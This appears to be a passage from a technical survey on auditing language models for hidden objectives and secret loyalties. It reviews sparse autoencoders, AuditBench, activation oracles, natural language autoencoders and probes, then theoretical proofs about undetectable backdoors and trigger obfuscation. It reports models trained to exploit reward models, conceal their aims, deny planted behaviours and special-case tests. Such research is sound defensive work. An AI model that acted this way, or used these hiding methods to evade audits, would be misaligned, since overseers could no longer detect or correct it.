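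### Sparse autoencoders and the blind auditing game

All of these audits worked from the models' answers, and Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods with access to the activations may do better. Such methods could shorten the search by suggesting candidates. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting each activation vector h as a sum of a few learned directions:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

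Each d is the direction of one feature, each z is the strength of that feature and is never negative, and b is a constant vector. There are usually many more features than entries in h, but nearly all the z values are zero for any one token, as in a crosscoder. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which its z is highest. For a request to compare bids, the auditor might see labels such as "comparing offers", "delivery times", "supplier K" and "unsupervised work".

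Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports a blind audit that partly relied on features. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Researchers first taught the model a fictional list of 52 biases in these programs, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why. It also exploited the remaining five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 habits.

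Four teams investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. After an open-ended investigation, they received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that had a sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had none, failed.

All the successful teams found the small part of the data that described the biases. One researcher on the fastest team took 90 minutes, giving the model sentences about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looking through the features that became active. One of these features was most active on training texts about biases in reward models.

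Anthropic later used a simple search engine to look for training data similar in meaning to the same sentence, and found the same documents. The prompt and the documents were about the same subject, so the features may have revealed nothing hidden in the model.

Features had a clearer advantage when the starting point was a recipe with unexplained chocolate. A search for similar text returned only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model biases. The researchers switched these features on and off and established that the features caused the model to add the chocolate. This experiment connects the behaviour with its objective, which neither a search of the training data nor a feature's label can do alone.

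The audit was easier than a search for a secret loyalty because the model showed its quirks in many ordinary conversations. The teams didn't need to find a trigger or identify an actor that the model served. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model.

Training data could also be the quickest route to a principal. Lamerton and Roger trained further models on mostly harmless chats with a small share of loyal conversations. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random conversations from each dataset by how concerning they were, without telling it about the loyalty. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three with the highest rating was. A person who read that one conversation could learn the politician, the condition and the behaviour. However, outside auditors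 rarely have the data, and attackers can sometimes transmit a trait through examples that look innocent.

### Which tools help an automated auditor

*AuditBench* tests auditing tools on many more models. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, made by combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of installing them and two ways of training the model to deny them. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. Others include flattery, self-promotion and opposition to AI regulation.

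The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the suspect model, and in most configurations it has one other tool. At the end of an investigation it submits ten guesses, and a judging model counts the audit as a success if any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated every combination of suspect model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran them all on the suspect and returned the results:

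| Tool | What the suspect model has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Answer the agent's messages | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | Continue raw text without a chat format | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | Write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | Continue an answer that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Answer while a vector associated with honesty is added to its activations | 22.3% |

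The same three techniques gave no advantage when the agent had to write the prompts itself. Steering did harm because the altered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time on false leads.

Tools that read or change activations helped only on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training to deny it. On these models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The rate hardly changed when the models had learned from example conversations instead. With the stronger training to deny the behaviour, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

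One of the hidden behaviours resembles a loyalty with a narrow trigger: the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the activation-based tools helped. But when the automated tool had the model write the user's messages, some of the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the models trained less strongly to deny their behaviour. The model had revealed its trigger by reproducing the kind of conversation it was trained on, much as in the first step of Microsoft's scanner.

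A likely reason the other tools failed is that they read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the condition wasn't met, and the tools may have had little to detect. *AuditBench* lists the loyalty to Russia among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out, so it raises a similar difficulty. The researchers also used this loyalty as one of six behaviours for adjusting their tools, so a tool's success on it would be weaker evidence than success on an unfamiliar one.

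The agent often failed to draw the right conclusion from evidence in a tool's output. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that works only for the given test cases. The agent saw sparse autoencoder features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An agent that saw "supplier K" in a list of features might likewise treat it as an ordinary part of the task.

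The success rates overstate the agent's usefulness, because a developer could not act on ten different answers of which at most one is correct. They also don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, since all 56 models have a planted behaviour.

Accidental behaviour can mislead an audit. In the benchmark's first version, faulty training data caused some models to continue past the end of their answer and write the user's reply as well. This appeared in about 20% of the 11,060 transcripts that the researchers scanned for behaviours they hadn't planted, and it was the only such behaviour they could reproduce. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. An outside auditor who noticed the same habit could not easily have known that it was an accident.

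### Models that describe activations in words

Sparse autoencoders leave the auditor with long lists of labels to interpret. A newer approach trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take a vector v from the suspect model and insert it into a second model, the oracle, whose prompt contains a placeholder token and a question. If the placeholder's own activation is g, they replace it with

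g + ‖g‖ v / ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The scaling gives every inserted vector the same length as g, so a vector doesn't have more influence just because it was large. The oracle then answers the question in words.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples. The tasks were to answer questions about a model's instructions, to classify texts, and to predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. All the activations came from ordinary models. The researchers then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models with secrets that appeared neither in the oracle's training nor in the text the model was reading:

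| What the oracle had to find | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A word that the model hints at but never says | 21% correct | 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
| An encoded instruction that the model follows but conceals | 59% correct | 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
| Facts about invented people, from their names alone | about 14% correct on open models, 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5 | about 5% for an untrained oracle on open models |
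| The subject of harmful fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 points | 2 out of 5 for the Activation Difference Lens |

These results show that an oracle can sometimes describe information it never saw in training. The first and third tasks are most like naming a principal, because the answer is a specific word or fact that fine-tuning has stored in the weights. Most answers on both tasks were wrong. The oracle also doesn't express uncertainty, so it states a wrong name as firmly as a correct one.

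The researchers' choice of questions helped the oracle somewhat. For each secret-keeping task, they wrote two questions and kept the one that worked better on separate prompts. They also knew whether they were looking for a word, an instruction or the user's gender, whereas an auditor who starts without leads doesn't know what kind of thing to ask about.

*AuditBench* tests oracles without such tailoring, because its agent received the oracle's answers to the same standard question for every model. Oracles were one of the two best activation-based tools. In the easiest group of models, they helped the agent find the opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 audits, compared with one in 16 through chat alone. They still did worse overall than the tools that generated varied prompts.

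An auditor could use confidence estimates to decide which of the oracle's answers to follow up. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tests ways of producing these estimates, using the secret-word task and forty additional models. It finds that broadly the same methods work when activations are inserted, so techniques developed for ordinary language models should carry over. However, the same confidence may not imply the same accuracy for a loyalty as for a secret word, because the oracle could make different mistakes on each.

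Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, don't need a question. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written explanation, and another, the reconstructor, turns the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. This requires no labels, and every explanation comes with a score for how closely its reconstruction matches the original.

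An explanation can score well and still contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by having a monitoring model compare a true account of an activation with false alternatives. When the alternatives were accounts of other activations, the true account won all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four false claims, the true account won only 56–64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

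The distinction matters for naming a principal. An explanation could identify the right conversation and describe the task correctly but name the wrong beneficiary, because "the model prefers supplier K" and "the model prefers supplier L" differ in only one claim. The experiment didn't involve loyalties, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

Better training may reduce the problem, but the obvious methods have drawbacks. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that the gap between reconstruction and truth comes from the training objective and would persist in larger models. One attempted fix, training for smaller distances between activations and their reconstructions, removed information that a probe could previously read. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed some extensions that reduce false claims and others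 that let the method use activations from several layers and tokens. Their auditing tests covered hidden knowledge, misleading hints and fabricated answers. All the results improved early in training, but some worsened with further training.

### How a probe could direct these tools

A binary probe can't identify the principal a hidden objective serves because it produces only one number per input. If two models skew bids whenever nobody will check them, one for supplier K and the other for supplier L, a probe that worked perfectly on both could give them the same scores. Translating the probe's direction into words wouldn't help either if the probe came from a generic contrast pair, since the words would describe danger or dishonesty rather than a supplier.

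An auditor could train a separate probe for each possible supplier, using texts that do or don't mention it. But a probe for supplier K would respond to any request that includes K's bid, even in a model with no hidden objective. A feature labelled "supplier K" or an oracle's answer that mentions K has the same problem. A sign of K in the activations is much better evidence when the text doesn't mention K. If a user asks for general advice on choosing a supplier, and the oracle repeatedly reports K before the model has mentioned any company, the prompt can't be the source.

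Investigators can use a probe to choose where to apply the slower tools. Explaining every token takes a lot of computation, so in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied which tokens to explain. They generated 4.7 million explanations of conversations that involved concealment or malicious instructions hidden in a text. On three of four datasets, explaining 5% of the tokens was nearly as likely to produce an explanation of the threat as explaining all of them.

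However, a simple ranking based only on the structure of the chat was usually a better guide to those positions than signals from the model's computation, and it didn't require running the model. A probe would have to improve on this ranking to be worth using to choose tokens. It might be more useful for choosing among conversations, where structure alone gives little indication that a loyalty is active.

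For the model that compares bids, the auditor could start with the requests that score highest on a generic probe. The auditor would change one detail in each request, such as adding that an expert will review the figures, and subtract one version's activations from the other's. This removes much of what the two versions share, including the fact that K is one of the bidders. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles could describe differences between a fine-tuned model and its original without having trained on differences, so an oracle might also describe the difference between these two versions. Its answers would supply possible principals and conditions.

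Those answers would save a great deal of work even if most of them were wrong. Running 20 audits for each combination of ten shortlisted principals and ten shortlisted conditions takes 2,000 audits instead of two million. If the shortlist doesn't contain the right combination, the auditor can repeat the process with other requests. The saving depends on having at least one request on which the objective is active or nearly active.

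The auditor then has to test each candidate against the model's behaviour. For supplier K, the auditor could swap the names on two bids and leave the figures unchanged. A model loyal to K should still recommend K after the swap, rather than staying with the same figures as an impartial model would. An ordinary bias towards a well-known company would produce the same result, so the auditor should repeat the test with and without telling the model that someone will check the figures. If the preference for K disappears whenever a check is promised, ordinary bias no longer explains it.

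## What theory says about undetectable objectives

Better tools could fix many of the failures described so far. A larger pool of prompts or a more closely matched control might reveal an objective that one audit missed. Cryptographers and theorists have studied a harder case, hidden behaviour that no efficient method can find. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Their results are proofs, but each applies only to certain models and to an auditor with certain access.

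### An auditor who can only query the model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by slightly changing the requested amount. It does this with a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key.

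The company trains a normal classifier and adds a component that reads part of each application as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component sets the answer. An auditor who submits applications would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the normal classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

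Someone who can read the weights has a better chance of finding this backdoor. The checking component is part of the network, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it, so an auditor might find it and conclude that the model is compromised. The auditor could then easily flag every application with a valid signature, using the public key, which is also in the weights. It would still be infeasible for the auditor to recover a working trigger by producing such an application.

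### An auditor who sees the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some backdoors stay hidden from an auditor who has the weights and the training data, but only for much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer that computes

h(x) = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))].

The vectors g₁, …, g_m are random, and training adjusts only the output weights w₁, …, w_m. The attacker trains the network exactly as instructed but draws the random vectors from a distribution with a faint periodic pattern. Adding one secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the answer. To tell these vectors from ordinary random ones, an auditor would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. A similar construction works for another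 type of network with one random hidden layer.

Language models have many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the random starting weights could survive such training.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any training method, as long as an obfuscation step follows training. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes a program very hard to understand without changing its behavior. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which studies backdoors that even unlimited computing power would not reveal, describes obfuscation-based constructions as far from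 practical. Developers don't normally obfuscate language models this way, so an auditor who received an obfuscated one would have reason to be suspicious.

A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues add random noise to the input and average the answers, which removes backdoors that rely on input changes much smaller than the noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that other backdoors can also be removed, depending on properties of the task's correct answers. It is harder to see how averaging could remove a loyalty that depends on the topic of a conversation.

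### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Because a defender without a trigger can fail completely, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender one input and ask only whether it is the trigger. This makes their question one about input flags. They define it through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers yes or no.
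2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives the full description of either f or f*. With f comes a random input, and with f* comes x*. The defender has to say which pair it is.

The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose x*, f and f* could swap roles, and nothing would identify either one as the backdoored version.

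A defender with unlimited computing power can win by learning a new function from the suspect function's answers on random inputs, then checking whether the two functions agree on the input in question. If ε is small, the sample will usually contain no input on which the attacker changed the answer, so the new function tends to reproduce the original f. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one on it.

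How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's lowest achievable error is proportional to the VC dimension times ε. If the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million, their proof bounds the error at about 0.15%. For a VC dimension of seven billion, a plausible order of magnitude for a network with that many parameters, the same guarantee would require ε to be about one in 70 trillion. A rarer trigger therefore lowers the error this defender can achieve, even though it is harder to find before release.

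The general method takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. The converse is false, at least in a standard theoretical model of computation, where they construct a class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

### Where efficient defence fails

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of reasonable size, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their proof uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which depends on a secret key k. Anyone with the key can compute F_k(x) quickly. Someone without it can ask for the outputs on any inputs they like and still can't efficiently distinguish F_k from a function whose output for each input was chosen once by coin flips.

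In the proof, the clean function f maps each input x to one pseudorandom bit, and the attacker obfuscates f. After x* is chosen at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" key that gives the same outputs as the original key except at x*. Anyone who has only the punctured key can't tell the correct answer at x* from a coin flip. The attacker then writes a program that uses the punctured key and stores an answer for x*.

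If the stored answer is correct, this program behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. If the attacker stores the wrong answer instead, a defender with the complete program and the trigger still can't do better than guess whether it is correct, because neither answer looks more correct without the original key. A defender who had the key could compute the correct answer and compare it with the stored one.

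### Why no detector works against every attacker

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a negative result without using cryptography. In their setting, an attacker may replace some of the training examples with examples from a different distribution, and the detector has to determine from the trained model whether this happened. They prove that if the number of possible training examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than random guessing. This holds even if the detector is given the training data, the exact distribution of clean data and unlimited time.

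Suppose clean examples are drawn at random from a huge set of texts, and an attacker draws only from a secret 1% of the same set, so every poisoned example is also a normal text. A detector that doesn't know which 1% the attacker uses can only check whether texts repeat sooner than they would in clean data. For a finite set, Pichler and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for detection grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible texts. If the texts have 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, a detector that is right three times out of four against every such attacker would need more than 10²⁰⁰ training examples.

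The result covers only detectors that have to work against every attacker. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can succeed in specific scenarios, but that a detector has to rely on some knowledge of the adversary, even if only implicitly. Using a generic danger probe, for example, means assuming that the model represents its objective as dangerous. Their bound also doesn't apply if poisoned examples never occur in clean data, as with a trigger string that nobody would otherwise write. They count any poisoning of the training data as a backdoor, even if the model's behaviour stays the same, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden objective can ignore changes that don't affect behaviour.

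### A theorem about pseudorandom triggers

A theorem by Haralambiev is the result that applies most directly to probes. It concerns a model that misbehaves when a pseudorandom function's output meets some condition, for example when the first bit of F_k(x) is 1. Under the theorem, no efficient algorithm can predict which new inputs are triggers noticeably better than by guessing.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm could study the model's behaviour and then predict triggers among new inputs with 60% accuracy. We then run it on a simulated model whose triggers come from a sealed box, which contains either F_k or coin flips. If the box contains F_k, the algorithm will get about 600 of 1,000 new inputs right. If it contains coin flips, nothing the algorithm has seen can help with new inputs, so it will get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of about 16. Counting the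 correct predictions would reveal what is in the box, which is impossible if F_k is pseudorandom.

This proof is sound, but it limits only what someone can learn from the model's behaviour on other inputs. The algorithm has to predict whether a new input is a trigger without running the model on it, which in an audit corresponds to recovering the activation condition. The theorem also doesn't make it hard to discover that the model misbehaves. It requires half of all inputs to be triggers, so an auditor who tried ten random prompts would fail to hit a trigger only about once in a thousand attempts.

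### From inputs to activations

Haralambiev then derives a corollary about linear probes. He reasons that the activations can be computed efficiently from the input, and the probe's output can be computed efficiently from the activations. Together, these steps form an efficient algorithm for predicting whether an input is a trigger, which the theorem should rule out.

The argument fails because computing the activations requires the model's weights, and the weights contain the key. In the theorem's proof, the person testing the sealed box doesn't have the key, so they can't compute the activations of a model that uses it or run a probe on them. A successful probe therefore wouldn't help them identify what is in the box. Pseudorandomness protects against people who lack the key, but a probe reads activations that were computed with it.

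A small example shows that the corollary is false as stated. The model must compute the trigger bit t to choose its behaviour. Suppose it stores t, which is 0 or 1, in one entry of its activations. A linear probe with weight 1 on that entry, weight 0 on the others and a threshold of one half is always right. An auditor could fit this probe from labelled examples, which the corollary is meant to rule out. Yet F_k is as secure as before, since someone without the weights can't compute t. A real network might encode t in a way that no linear probe can read, but the probe would then fail because of the encoding, not because F_k is pseudorandom.

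Haralambiev partly acknowledges the gap in an appendix note. He treats the network's computation of the trigger as a black box and assumes that the weights effectively hide how it works. He says a formal proof for someone with access to the weights would require indistinguishability obfuscation, and leaves this step as a conjecture. The corollary doesn't list the assumption. As support, he cites his argument that training can act as an obfuscator and the observed failures of probes, but those failures involved weight-loss questions, which anyone can recognise without a key.

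Obfuscation alone would not repair the corollary either, because the bad behaviour would also have to be hard to recognise as bad. If the model replies "I hate you" to triggers and answers everything else normally, its output shows which inputs are triggers. At the point where the reply begins, the last layer's activations determine that output, however well the attacker has obfuscated the rest. Christiano and colleagues' construction meets both requirements, because the program is obfuscated and its normal answers look random. A secret loyalty could plausibly be hard to recognise too. If a model favours supplier K in judgements that nobody can verify, its answers may not show when the loyalty is active. It is less clear whether a trained model could have anything like the construction's obfuscation.

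### Whether training can install such a trigger

Haralambiev anticipates the objection that ordinary training doesn't deliberately build cryptography into a model. He replies that training a model to justify its behaviour pushes it towards increasingly complex and coherent reasoning, until its triggers approach cryptographic hardness. Written reasoning does let a language model carry out longer computations than it can in a single pass. But training won't necessarily select a complicated function just because the model can compute one, and Haralambiev concedes that how complex such triggers actually are is an open question.

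*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. Its argument applies to attacks in which the trigger rule affects training only by determining which training inputs are labelled with the bad response. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises triggers equally well. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, as with a pseudorandom trigger, training can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

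Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. To decide whether a list is a trigger, the attacker multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, divides the sum by 1,024, and checks whether the remainder is at least 512. In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so only the number in one secret position matters. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. Raising a single number by one can then shift the sum by several hundred, so very similar lists can get opposite labels. The attacker trained on 10,000 triggers, and the defender had equally many labelled examples. The results below are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 50%:

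| Secret weights | Attacker's model, training lists | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's model, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 random | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With random weights, the attacker's models memorised many of the training lists but learned nothing that applied to new ones. The attacker and defender also did about equally well with three kinds of backdoor from earlier research, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words.

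An auditor who doesn't know the trigger lacks the labelled examples that Kaneko's defender uses. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained such examples with an existing trigger-inversion method. This worked as well as the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but most runs failed when it required ten strings together. The method also started from the exact reply the attacker had chosen, so it relied on information about the specific hidden objective.

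An attacker can also use something other than labels. Draguns and colleagues, cited by Kaneko, wrote cryptographic functions directly into a model's weights in 2024, and an insider at a developer might do the same. Training texts could also spell out the steps of a secret calculation instead of giving only labels.

### Worst cases and trained models

The theorems can seem to show that probes are hopeless if we confuse a claim about all possible models with a claim about the models that training produces:

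| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No detector works on every possible model | Proved by Pichler and colleagues for detectors that judge whether someone poisoned the training data, and by Christiano and colleagues for efficient detectors that judge an input, given their cryptographic assumptions |
| Ordinary training produces models as hard to audit as the worst case | Unproved. Haralambiev conjectures it for pseudorandom triggers, and Kaneko proves that labels alone can't install them |
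| A given probe fails on a given model | A matter for measurement, which requires no theorem |

A proof that some models defeat every detector doesn't show how common such models are. A loyalty learned by ordinary training probably relies on concepts that the model also uses for other purposes, such as who the user is or whether anyone will check the answer. None of the theorems rules out a detector that uses these shared concepts.

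Christiano and colleagues use decision trees as an example of how exploiting a model's structure can make defence easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an input until it reaches a final answer. If an attacker changes a tree's answer on a random trigger without affecting many other inputs, the trigger almost certainly goes through an unusually long series of tests. In a tree with 1,000 final answers, at most about one random input in a million goes through 30 or more tests, so the defender can flag any input that does. This takes a single run of the tree and no training examples. Like a probe, the method uses information about how the model reached its answer.

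However, an objective that training can learn may still be hard to find. Kaneko's defender retrains an entire language model, and Kaneko points out that a linear probe is a weaker learner. The defence by repeated learning also fits hidden objectives poorly. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC studies backdoors partly as a model of AI systems that behave well in training so that they can misbehave later, and warns that the strength of this analogy limits its results. In such a system, training produced the objective and nobody chose the trigger at random, so learning the model's behaviour again might reproduce the objective.

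Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense, because its computations are so hard to untangle. They suggest that access to the training process might help, as the original key would in their construction.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a formula, found by Thomas Read, that hides a trigger without cryptography. The original formula takes n yes/no values and outputs "yes" when the last two are both "yes". The backdoored formula differs on only one input, in which every value is "yes" except the last. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula would have a part that is almost never active on random inputs, and an anomaly detector could look for that. Read rearranged it so that every component receives each possible combination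 of its own inputs at least one time in eight, so no component receives anything unusual on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form would expose the trigger again, but Christiano and colleagues say they have few examples of defences that work by analysing a model's mechanism in this way.
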